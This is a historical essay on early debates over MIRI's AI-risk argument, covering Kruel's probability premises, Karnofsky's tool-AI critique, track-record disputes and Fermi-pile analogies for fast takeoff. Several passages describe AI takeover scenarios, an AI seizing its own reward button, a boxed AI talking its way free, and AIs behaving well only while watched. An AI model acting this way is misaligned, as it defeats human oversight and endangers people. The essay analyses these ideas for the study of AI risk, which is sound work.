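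Some LessWrong readers found Goertzel's complaint odd, since his version matched what they had been reading for years. But another reader said he had got fragility wrong. The main worry was that programmers would fail to put human values into the machine in the first place, whereas Goertzel had described values that start out roughly right and then drift. His evidence from history bears mostly on drift. Without an agreed text, a critic could easily argue against a claim the institute did not make, and its defenders could always tell him he had the wrong version.

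One reader suggested that somebody could refute Goertzel by linking to a well-organised statement of the argument, and that the institute should urgently write one if none existed. MIRI's five theses provided a short statement in 2013, though without probabilities. The complaint persists in a more recent essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which objects that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares neither lay out their premises cleanly nor offer a theory that data could refute.

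Goertzel wanted the evidence to come from early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers. Researchers would study these systems' thinking and ethical behavior, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to build something more powerful, and he allowed that they might pause. The plan assumes that early systems will not take off by themselves. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, so a takeoff from a cruder system would prove him wrong.

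In a comment that Kruel passed on to LessWrong, Goertzel said more bluntly that the first human-level AGIs would not be smart enough to redesign themselves into superintelligences. He also warned that the institute's supporters tended to confuse learning with self-modification. A reader replied that toddlers turn themselves into adults, but toddlers do this by learning and growing over many years, with a lot of help.

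Goertzel also lacked data for his hopes. He suggested that high intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. A LessWrong reader mentioned human psychopaths in the discussion, and their example suggests that high intelligence can exist without that sense of connection.

Another reader defended the Scary Idea by drawing on experience with ordinary software. Programmers are bad at predicting what a complex program will do in untested situations, and untested parts nearly always contain bugs, so the part of a self-improving AI that is supposed to keep people alive would probably contain bugs too. This is the sort of evidence Hanson wanted, because it comes from a familiar field. It is better evidence that something will go wrong than that the result will be a capable AI pursuing the wrong goal, since many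 bugs make a program crash. Programmers also find most bugs by running the program, which is more or less what Goertzel planned to do.

By January 2012 the two sides were talking in public. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opened with a list of points the two men agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

### A request for numbers

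On 1 November 2010, Kruel responded to Goertzel's essay with "What I would like the SIAI to publish". He asked for a paper that explained, as concisely and mathematically as possible, how the institute or anyone it had convinced came to make Friendly AI a top priority. He wanted it to give their probabilities and show how they had reached those numbers rather than others. He also wanted it to say what the institute wanted AGI researchers to do, and to consider whether too much caution might itself be dangerous, for instance by delaying technology that could prevent a natural catastrophe.

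He named two models for the paper. In one, the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok explained how they judged the importance of deflecting asteroids. Craters and telescope surveys give a rough idea of how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth. If an impact that kills a billion people happens once in a million years, the average toll is a thousand deaths a year. Anyone who thinks the frequency is wrong can change it and recalculate.

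His other model was Hanson's estimate for the simulation argument, which holds that we may be living in a computer simulation. Nobody has counts of simulated worlds, so such an estimate depends much more on judgement. By choosing it, Kruel showed that he would accept educated guesses if he could see each of them. The institute could have met this request in 2010 without any new data.

Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, had warned people that July not to take the numbers so seriously and to think in terms of subjective probability distributions. Estimates by two LessWrong readers show why both he and Kruel had a point. One guessed that 75 per cent of AGIs would modify themselves, that 95 per cent of these would make a backup first, and that half of the methods for comparing versions would keep the improvements and discard the failures, which came to about 35 per cent overall.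 The other thought that over 99 per cent of human-level AGIs would have designs that made significant self-improvement unlikely. Neither had data, so the figures were no reason to believe either of them. But the figures did show that the two readers disagreed more than thirtyfold, and that much of the disagreement was about how many designs could improve themselves at all.

### The empty sky

A note to Kruel's November post contains the one observational test he proposed. Short of building AGI, he thought, the sky offered the only data that could count against the institute's fears. He gave the argument in a few sentences. With the steps he left unstated, it runs as follows:

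1. Life is not unique to Earth, so at least one other technological civilisation has arisen in the observable universe.
2. If unfriendly AI is as likely as the institute fears, some such civilisation has built one.
3. An AI with almost any goal keeps acquiring matter and energy, far beyond its home planet.
4. Activity on that scale would leave traces that people could see from Earth.
5. Nobody has seen any.

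Kruel concluded, cautiously, that unfriendly AI might not be the most dangerous risk to worry about.

The empty sky shows that at least one of the first four steps is false, but not which. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that other civilisations are common enough for step 1 and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that runaway AIs expand visibly. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25 per cent. An empty sky rules out the one in which civilisations are common and their AIs expand, leaving three that are equally likely. The probability of visible expansion falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and the probability that civilisations are rare rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Someone who was already 90 per cent sure that civilisations were rare would lower the probability of expansion only from 50 to 47 per cent.

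An empty sky is better evidence against slow expansion than against fast expansion. If an AI sets out from 100 million light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, it arrives only about a million years after the first light from its departure. Observers on Earth see nothing before that light arrives, and they may not survive the AI's arrival.

Even knowing whether AIs expand through space would tell us little about whether they are dangerous. A Friendly AI might also expand on behalf of its makers, so an empty sky is evidence against both Friendly and dangerous AIs that expand. An AI that destroyed its makers but didn't expand would leave nothing for astronomers to see. Kruel's test bears mainly on the claim that AIs with almost any goal would gather resources without limit. Finding a galaxy being dismantled would strongly support that claim.

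### Nine premises

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), Kruel turned his doubts into a list. He was answering a LessWrong user who had asked for the best compact statement of the argument from fast takeoff, which suggests that people still had trouble finding one. Five of his premises concern an intelligence explosion:

1. Fast, dangerous recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
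2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default result of creating AGI.
5. The development of AGI happens quickly.

Four more concern the institute as a charity:

6. It can solve the problem of Friendly AI.
7. It does not increase the risk from AI.
8. It does not make the worst outcomes worse, for example through a nearly Friendly AI that keeps people alive in misery.
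9. It makes sense to support it now.

Kruel wrote the probability of FOOM as

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

where ∧ means "and", and used the same form for the charity. If all nine premises were independent, a probability of 80 per cent for each would give about 13 per cent for the whole list, and 95 per cent for each would give 63 per cent.

But simple multiplication requires the premises to be independent. In general, each probability has to assume that the earlier premises are true:

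P(A ∧ B ∧ C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A ∧ B)

Kruel's first three premises are not independent, because anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. If someone gives logical possibility a probability of 90 per cent, physical possibility 70 per cent and economic feasibility 50 per cent, multiplying them gives 31.5 per cent. But the probability that all three premises are true is 50 per cent, because the economic premise already includes the other two. The distinction between them is still useful, as Kruel's example of antimatter shows. Half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, but he cited an estimate that producing it would take two billion years.

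Multiplying probabilities is also misleading when several routes lead to the same outcome. An AI might gain power through a sudden takeoff, by spreading copies of itself, or because people gradually hand over control. If each route had an independent 20 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If all three depended on the same hidden condition and always happened together, it would still be 20 per cent. Shulman made a related point in 2010, when he warned that any specific story of an AI gaining power would carry burdensome details. Each story may be improbable even if the general outcome is not.

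Repeated attempts have a similar effect. The LessWrong reader who thought that fewer than 1 per cent of AGIs could improve themselves significantly added that what mattered was whether the number would be zero or one. If 200 independent projects each had a 1 per cent chance of producing such an AI, the chance of at least one would be about 87 per cent.

Kruel's premises about the charity are separate from whether AI is dangerous, and a donor could not decide where to give on evidence of danger alone. He imagined that unfriendly AI had a 60 per cent chance of wiping people out and some other risk had a 10 per cent chance. If donors were six times as likely to solve the other problem, money would do equal good in either place.

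Kruel also gave reasons to doubt particular premises, and these arguments can be checked against the world. He imagined a hundred leading scientists and strategists sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would run out of ammunition, because making more takes an industry they could not bring. He argued that an AI would likewise need the industry of a whole civilisation. This is a good reason to doubt that cleverness alone is enough, though the visitors could also hire Romans, much as Shulman expected an AI to use people.

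He also thought an AI could not hide a plan for world domination. To improve itself safely, it would have to predict what its improved versions would do, and its makers could use the same methods to predict the AI. Lying, he wrote, "is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection". But developers can read every number inside a modern neural network and still often cannot tell what it will do.

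## Holden Karnofsky and GiveWell: find ways to be shown wrong

Karnofsky came to the subject as a charity evaluator at GiveWell, which in its early years looked for charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and ready to expand. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can track nets and cases of malaria, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a research group has prevented. In July 2010 a reader of GiveWell's blog remarked that Friendly AI did not suit GiveWell's standard methodology, and Karnofsky agreed.

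Donors kept asking Karnofsky about the institute, so he looked for something else to check. He wanted evidence about the people who made the institute's estimates, whereas Kruel wanted the institute to set out the estimates themselves. Karnofsky reasoned that if these people could think unusually well about a machine nobody had built, they should also be able to do impressive things in fields where outsiders could judge the results.

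### Patents, products and a terminal disease

Karnofsky put this to Jasen Murray and others from the institute in an interview in February 2011. He told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival. He suspected that their particular work would not help, but he gave this intuition little weight because he knew so little about AI research. Instead, he considered the opinions of people who should know more. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed with it for the same reasons he did.

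Karnofsky therefore asked for achievements, meaning things that many people had tried to do and few had managed. His examples were patents, publications and commercially viable innovations. He thought a team with rare insight ought to be able to produce these, though he did not think the institute's mission required them. Trying would also make the staff accountable to "something other than your own intuitions".

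The institute accepted part of this. Its researchers were trying to publish in academic journals, and Michael Vassar, then its president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the research on confusing subjects such as nutrition. The staff blamed their lack of results on changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare but had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. Karnofsky found this understandable but said that, as an outsider, he would wait for the achievements.

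They disagreed about commercial products. The staff feared that any knowledge general enough to be useful for AGI might help somebody build an unfriendly AGI first. Karnofsky suggested sticking to harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The institute's caution looks better in hindsight, because in 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, for translation. But secrecy also removes evidence, because an outsider cannot tell whether a group that publishes nothing has dangerous insights or none at all.

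Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. According to the institute, Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to its ideas and had found none. The two spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, continued by email, and published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom it would be absurd to insist that a cure also be useful in another field.

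The comparison supports funding research on the disease, but Karnofsky was asking whether these were the right doctors, and a dying patient has good reason to ask about a doctor's record. Tallinn offered some evidence that they were, saying that as a lifelong programmer he could vouch for the staff's intelligence and their grasp of the problem.

Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the call and doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for this comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they expected, and trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so early was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

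Karnofsky later summed up what he had learned in a note quoted in the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*. He thought he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy (such as how to act on low probabilities) and about how people would be likely to use AI. If he was right, experiments on software would not have settled most of their disagreement.

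### The world's largest bet

By May 2012 Karnofsky no longer thought that his objections were a layman's misunderstandings. The first of the three main objections in his post used the lack of experiments as an argument against the institute's own plan. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had designed a vastly superhuman AI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. If the institute then switched the AI on, he put the probability of an outcome as bad as that from an unfriendly AI at more than 90 per cent.

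He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and then find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure", even after decades of practice. Karnofsky added that the programmers might correctly build in the values they had in mind, but those values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the AI might have a flawed model of the world, which might not become apparent until the AI had already changed its surroundings a great deal. His underlying intuition was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", meaning repeated rounds of trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting it.

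Multiplying probabilities, as with Kruel's premises, can produce a figure like Karnofsky's 90 per cent. A design with ten independent parts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right the first time, works about 11 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent each, it works about 82 per cent of the time. Karnofsky estimated neither the number of parts nor their reliability, so his figure is a judgement about complex plans in general. Testing parts one by one is the usual way to raise their reliability from 80 to 98 per cent, which is why he cared so much about experiments.

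In June 2012, Yudkowsky replied by asking what Karnofsky already knew that all those intelligent people would miss. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that the number of traps is limited. He also denied expecting a proof to guarantee safety. He thought an AI whose goals provably survived self-modification might work, but one built without any proofs would certainly fail. He added that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for wrong guesses. He and Karnofsky therefore agreed that being unable to try again made the problem much harder, but disagreed about whether theory could make up for it.

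The objection relies on the institute's premise that a small error in an AI's goals would be catastrophic. Anyone who thinks a small error would do less harm should expect better odds. Karnofsky thought the institute's whole scenario unlikely. In his third objection, he gave a probability of over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would be more or less irrelevant.

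### Trying out goals with tool AI

In his second objection, Karnofsky suggested a way to get the missing experiments. He distinguished "agents" from "tools". Both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows a person the action and its likely consequences. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car.

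An AGI that ran as a tool would let people test goals before giving them to an agent. They could ask it what an agent with certain goals would do, read the forecast, change the goals and ask again. Karnofsky thought a tool could even take part in self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a new tool for people to examine. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on why AGI would have to be an agent.

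Tallinn had already objected in 2011 that somebody could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer. Karnofsky accepted that a tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but thought Friendliness research would not help much with that, because a greedy or malicious owner would ignore it. Companies have since connected question-answering language models to programs that carry out their suggestions, so Tallinn was right that this step would be easy.

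Karnofsky's view of feedback loops made him distrust the institute's theory, and in the same emails he applied that view to the AI itself. A chess program can improve by trial and error because its programmers can simulate chess perfectly. Nobody can simulate the whole world for an AI trying to become more generally intelligent. Evolution took millions of years of trial and error in the real world to develop human intelligence, and the AI would not have that long. Even a very capable AI might therefore be unable to tell which changes to its own methods were improvements. If so, takeoff would be slower than the institute expected.

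In his reply on tool AI, Yudkowsky questioned whether people could understand what a tool showed them. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a search through billions of positions. A tool might likewise propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. Requiring explanations that people can understand also causes problems. If the program picks whichever explanation leads users to the most accurate beliefs, it may favour predictions that come true only because the users believe them.

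Biologists could still make the protein and test it in a laboratory. Tool AI therefore allows experiments where people can try a suggestion on a small scale and undo the damage if it fails. It helps much less with a plan to reorganise the world economy, or with a forecast of how a superhuman agent would behave over decades. The institute was worried about these cases, in which people would mostly have to trust the tool's answer without testing it.

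Yudkowsky also proposed that if somebody specified an AI design precisely enough, he would show a neutral judge how its mathematics would go wrong. As a past success, he cited AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter realised after talking to the institute's staff that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward button. A series of such contests would have been a real test of the institute's skill without requiring anybody to build anything dangerous. But a single case, about a machine that nobody could build, is weak support for the claim that nearly every design would fail.

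### What would have changed Karnofsky's mind

Under the heading "Resistance to feedback loops", Karnofsky accused the institute of passing up chances to test itself. It had begun to publish a strategic plan and monthly updates, but he saw no clear goals to measure it by, only basic ones like designing a new website and vague ones like publishing more papers. He also had not seen it admit falling short and explain what it would change. He still proposed testing the institute by whether it could get endorsements and produce harmless innovations, preferably ones that people would pay for.

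People had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil as endorsers of the institute, but he had found no public statement in which either agreed with its specific views, and their talks suggested to him that they disagreed. A clear statement from them in support of Friendliness theory would have shifted his opinion "somewhat".

The institute had invited this scrutiny by suggesting that its staff and supporters were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he said they did not show superior rationality, just as good essays about basketball do not show that their author can play. He thought the best evidence of it would be successful businesses, prestigious prizes, clear innovations, or wealth and power.

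Karnofsky ended by explaining how the institute could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies if its executive director or a majority of its board approved them for publication. He said he might also change his views if the institute gained more impressive achievements or endorsements. He did not name any observation about AI that would persuade him.

After seeing a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence as an organisation, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this admission in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser listed the institute's changes since September 2011 in a comment under the post, and followed it with a full response in July 2012. Two of the changes exposed the institute's ideas to outside judgement. It expected to publish more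 peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined, and it had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up its decision theory for a leading journal.

Most of the other changes concerned management, such as a donor database, proper bookkeeping and closer checks on the bank accounts. A thief had taken $118,803, more than a fifth of the 2009 budget, before the institute noticed. Muehlhauser remarked that much of this management advice was in a beginners' guide to running nonprofits. Although the institute planned to train other people in rationality, he attributed its delay in making these changes to "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money.

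### A jury, a tournament and a Harry Potter story

Track records came up again on LessWrong in 2013, in the thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* Yudkowsky answered that, as far as he could see, nobody else was doing similar work, and that funding research on a neglected problem normally brings progress. A reader called Furcas objected that progress was not the same as success, since MIRI would have to solve the whole problem before somebody else built an AGI.

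Yudkowsky then pointed to things he had done that people would have called impossible. In the AI-Box Experiment, a role-play, he played a confined AI and persuaded the other player to release it. He had also written a hugely popular Harry Potter story and used it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that an estimation method that would have ruled out these successes should not be trusted when it rules out Friendly AI.

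The most detailed criticism came from Shulman, who had done research for the institute. He said Yudkowsky's confidence was weak evidence because Yudkowsky had also been confident before his failures. The failures Shulman listed included an early plan to build an AI before nanotechnology wars in 2015, a commercial software venture, and Flare. He thought Yudkowsky's verbal ability, already visible in early essays, explained the successes well enough. A popular story is good evidence that its author can write another one, but much weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

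Yudkowsky in turn asked what was the least impressive thing he could do next that would show Shulman's way of estimating to be wrong. The question was fair because a sceptic who can explain away every success also holds a view that cannot be tested. Shulman suggested that a jury of AI experts could judge the output of MIRI's workshops, as far as possible without knowing whose work it was. If the jury found it many times more productive than the work of people with similar or better credentials, he would accept that his model was badly wrong.

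Yudkowsky called evaluation by academics "a terrible test" for ideas without overwhelming evidence. He said that molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom, would have failed it. Shulman replied that academics had done rather well on nanotechnology. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had judged it possible, he said, and the field was far behind the schedule of its leading advocate, Eric Drexler, as sceptics had expected.

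Shulman also said he would give more weight to Yudkowsky's views if Yudkowsky predicted technology and geopolitics well in DAGGRE, a public forecasting tournament based at Hanson's university. Yudkowsky was willing to do this if enough people agreed that it mattered, it took little effort, and some of those people promised in writing to donate large sums if he did well. He expected the next group of pessimists to dismiss the result anyway.

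He mentioned that he had recently got about nine out of ten questions right on a test that asked for answers with 90 per cent confidence. A well-calibrated person would average nine, but ten questions are too few to show much. Someone whose "90 per cent" answers are right only 80 per cent of the time would score nine out of ten about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the well-calibrated person, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. For 90 right answers out of 100, the ratio would be about 39, so a tournament would have been worth the trouble.

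Even a strong record in other fields supports a claim about AI only indirectly. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the institute's staff have exceptional judgement. The donor gives their warning about AI a 40 per cent chance of being right if their judgement is exceptional and a 10 per cent chance if it is not, or 13 per cent overall. Suppose also that people with exceptional judgement have a 30 per cent chance of building a successful translation program, and other people have a 5 per cent chance. If the staff succeed, the probability that their judgement is exceptional rises from 10 to 40 per cent, but the probability that their warning is right rises only from 13 to 22 per cent. If they try and fail, the probability that the warning is right falls to about 12 per cent.

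The effect would be larger if the test drew on the same skills as the claim. Shulman acknowledged that DAGGRE was imperfect in this respect because most of its technology questions were about the short term. He also predicted that the best forecasters among successful people who knew machine learning would give estimates of MIRI's chances much closer to his own than to Yudkowsky's. Anyone could have checked this by surveying those forecasters, whether or not Yudkowsky entered a tournament.

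### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later came to see AI as a serious risk, but not because the institute passed his tests. He explained why in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts. Since the experts did not endorse the institute, he thought they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish, and he guessed that these involved the difference between tools and agents.

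This assumption implied predictions about people, and they failed. After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he got the impression that AI researchers were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns and had no particular arguments against them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a similar case more carefully. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it, but it attracted much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in giving AI the right values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been "falsified".

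Developments in AI also helped change Karnofsky's mind. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had thought both outcomes possible but unlikely. These developments weakened his hope that people could test an AI's goals by reading a clear report of its reasoning.

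He came to put less weight on feedback loops as well. Studying the history of philanthropy, he found many successes that had involved less trial and error than he expected and had stayed fairly close to the original plan. He also decided that people with impressive achievements were often too busy to think carefully about unfamiliar subjects. He now valued long and careful thought about AI risk more than a record of success elsewhere, and he believed nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

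Most of this removes a reason for doubt without adding direct evidence of danger. If experts have no good counterargument because they have never considered the question, an outsider can infer very little from their silence. Karnofsky also came to trust a community's judgement partly because it had drawn attention to AI risk early, which is a success only if the risk is real. He acknowledged that this was far from settled. He mentioned that he shared a house with a colleague who had close ties to that community, though he thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor influence.

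In later writing he argued that AI safety is hard to measure. An AI that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have learned to behave well when people are watching. Good behaviour while people are in control may also be weak evidence of what it would do once they are not.

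## The reply that the first dangerous system allows no safe experiment

Well before Karnofsky wrote about how hard AI safety is to measure, the institute's defenders were arguing that tests could not settle the matter. In 2010 Wedrifid replied to Kruel by asking who would be insane enough to "experiment with destroying the world", a short version of an argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already made at length.

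In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He accepted, as Hanson later would, that people learn to manage most dangers by trial and error, even serious ones such as epidemics and nuclear accidents. But he thought this approach could not work where a single error might leave nobody able to learn from it. People would have to foresee such threats, act before seeing an example, and accept the sacrifices involved.

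One threat on Bostrom's list was a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He wrote that this could happen if the machine's intelligence gave it enough power.

Bostrom considered the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, to be the first existential risk that people created. Some of those involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still called the test a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. Nobody could safely settle the question by setting off a bomb, so physicists calculated, using physics already tested in laboratories, whether burning air would lose energy faster than it released it.

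Bostrom's statement that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" is true of the final disaster, but people may be able to learn from smaller accidents before it. His own paper describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but a similar change might make smallpox deadlier. People thus learned from a small accident about a danger that nobody would dare to test. The institute's critics expected similar warnings from AI.

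### Passing every test and then failing

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky used a story to explain how a system can pass its developers' tests and still fail elsewhere. In the story, US Army researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on fifty photos of tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone, and it correctly classified all of the hundred photos they had held back. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. In the researchers' photos, the tanks had all appeared on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report and warned that the story might be apocryphal, but he said that failures of this type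 are a major concern for people who build neural networks.

An AI that grows more capable faces a much larger change of conditions. Early on, its programmers are smarter than it is and can rewrite it whenever they like, but later they may need its consent. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal is to produce whatever its network classifies as a smiling human face. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by doing useful work for people, so it seems to have the goals its makers intended. Once it is powerful enough, it can fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Its behavior changes because its options have changed, though its goal is the same throughout and it never needed to deceive anyone.

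The tank story also gives some support to testing, since the Pentagon found the fault by trying new photos, before the system was used in combat. Developers can likewise put an AI in a simulated world where it seems to have more power than it does. But the testers have to think of the difference that matters, and the Army's researchers did not think of the weather. Testers also cannot safely give an AI real power over everyone, so they have to rely on it behaving in the simulation as it would in the real world.

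Yudkowsky concluded that a safe design could not depend on people monitoring the AI, rewriting it or controlling its rewards against its will. The AI had to be one that did not want to hurt them. His model for work that has to be right the first time was the design of computer chips. Chipmakers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so they use mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. But such a proof shows only that a chip matches its specification. Karnofsky later objected to the institute's plan partly because its specification of good goals might be wrong, and there would be no second chance to correct it.

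In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) admitted that AI was the hardest global risk to discuss. There were no statistics to consult, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no well-confirmed model that could rule out a disaster, as there is for some proposed accidents in physics. He thought this made AI more worrying. The lack of statistics and models is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AI will be safe and anyone who is sure of catastrophe.

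### Fermi's pile and a sphere of plutonium

Yudkowsky used the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction to illustrate how little time people might have. Enrico Fermi's team started the reaction in a Chicago squash court on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite reached a k of 1.0006.

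After n generations, the number of neutrons has grown by a factor of kⁿ. The number of generations needed to double it is therefore

n = ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,156

The doubling time depends on the length of a generation. According to the 2008 chapter, every 100 fissions release 242 neutrons within about 0.0001 seconds and another 1.58 after an average of ten seconds. The late neutrons raise the average generation to about 0.065 seconds, which Yudkowsky rounded to 0.1. At 0.1 seconds per generation, doubling takes 116 seconds, close to the two minutes that Fermi's team observed.

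If the late neutrons were not needed, a generation would last 0.0001 seconds and doubling would take about 0.12 seconds. Fermi ran the pile for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000. At the faster rate, the same growth would have taken 1.6 seconds.

Physicists call a pile "prompt critical" if the immediate neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. Late neutrons make up 1.58 / 243.58 of the total, or 0.65 per cent. In Fermi's pile, the immediate neutrons alone had a factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so the reaction would have died away without the late ones. For the immediate neutrons alone to reach 1.0006, k would have to be about 1.0071. Raising k by about two thirds of a per cent would have made the pile double a thousand times as fast.

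Yudkowsky used the example again on 3 December 2008, in his debate with Hanson, to answer the idea that growth would speed up smoothly and leave people plenty of time to react. If an accident makes a sphere of plutonium prompt critical, he wrote in Hanson and Yudkowsky, its neutron output can double in a tenth of a second and deliver a fatal dose before anyone can draw a breath. He argued that people who wanted a good future could not rely on "luck and later correction". The tenth of a second applies to a pile like Fermi's, where graphite slows the neutrons. In a bare metal sphere, the output would double in well under a thousandth of a second, which strengthens his point about reaction times.

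The comparison is a good answer to anyone who expects a slow takeoff just because AI research has been slow. Physicists took years to build the pile, adding material layer by layer, but once k passed 1, the reaction grew at a speed set by neutrons. Steady work can therefore produce an abrupt change. The comparison does not show that AI has such a threshold, or that anything would happen quickly once an AI crossed it.

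For AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Nobody had measured it. The length of a generation matters just as much. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers, like neutrons, are much faster than human thought. But new chips and large programs still take months or years to develop, even though computers have carried out billions of steps a second for years. If each round of self-improvement needed a month of experiments, the doubling time would be 96 years with a k of 1.0006 and one month with a k of 2.

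Nuclear accidents are also local. In 1945 and 1946, two physicists at Los Alamos died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core. Their colleagues investigated, and the laboratory stopped assembling such cores by hand. The nuclear example supports Yudkowsky's warning about speed, but he needed other arguments to show that an AI accident would leave nobody to investigate.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons in the chapter for assuming that an AI's intelligence might jump by any amount. The assumption was cautious, it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and he thought large jumps were probable. The first two are reasons to plan for a jump even if one is unlikely. Only the third is a prediction, and the first two are not evidence for it.

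### How Fermi knew when to stop

Fermi's experiment was itself a first try at something dangerous, in the middle of a large city, and it went as he had predicted. Below the threshold, a single neutron starts a chain that dies out after producing an average total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons, counting the first. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Physicists can therefore measure how close a pile is to the threshold while it is still harmless. Fermi calculated that his pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. As his team withdrew the last control rod in stages, he marked the point where the radiation would level off, and it levelled off there. Before the final stage, he announced that this time it would keep climbing.

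Chicago Pile-1 had few of the safeguards that people now expect of a reactor, and young men waiting for their draft notices had stacked its bricks. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, argues that the pile was safe because Fermi understood it. It adds that AI researchers understand their systems far less well and should not push on towards an unknown threshold.

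Even good theory can fail, as it did in the Castle Bravo test, which the supplement also describes. The hydrogen bomb was three times as powerful as its designers expected because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. If Fermi had missed something comparable, part of Chicago might have become uninhabitable. The possibility of such surprises is a reason for caution with AI, but it is not evidence of how likely they are.

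The history of the pile also supports those who asked the institute for evidence. Fermi's understanding came from years of experiments, most of them harmless. He could test his theory below the threshold even though going above it was dangerous. If the institute understood AI well enough to expect an explosion, it might also have been able to predict where some harmless measurement would level off.

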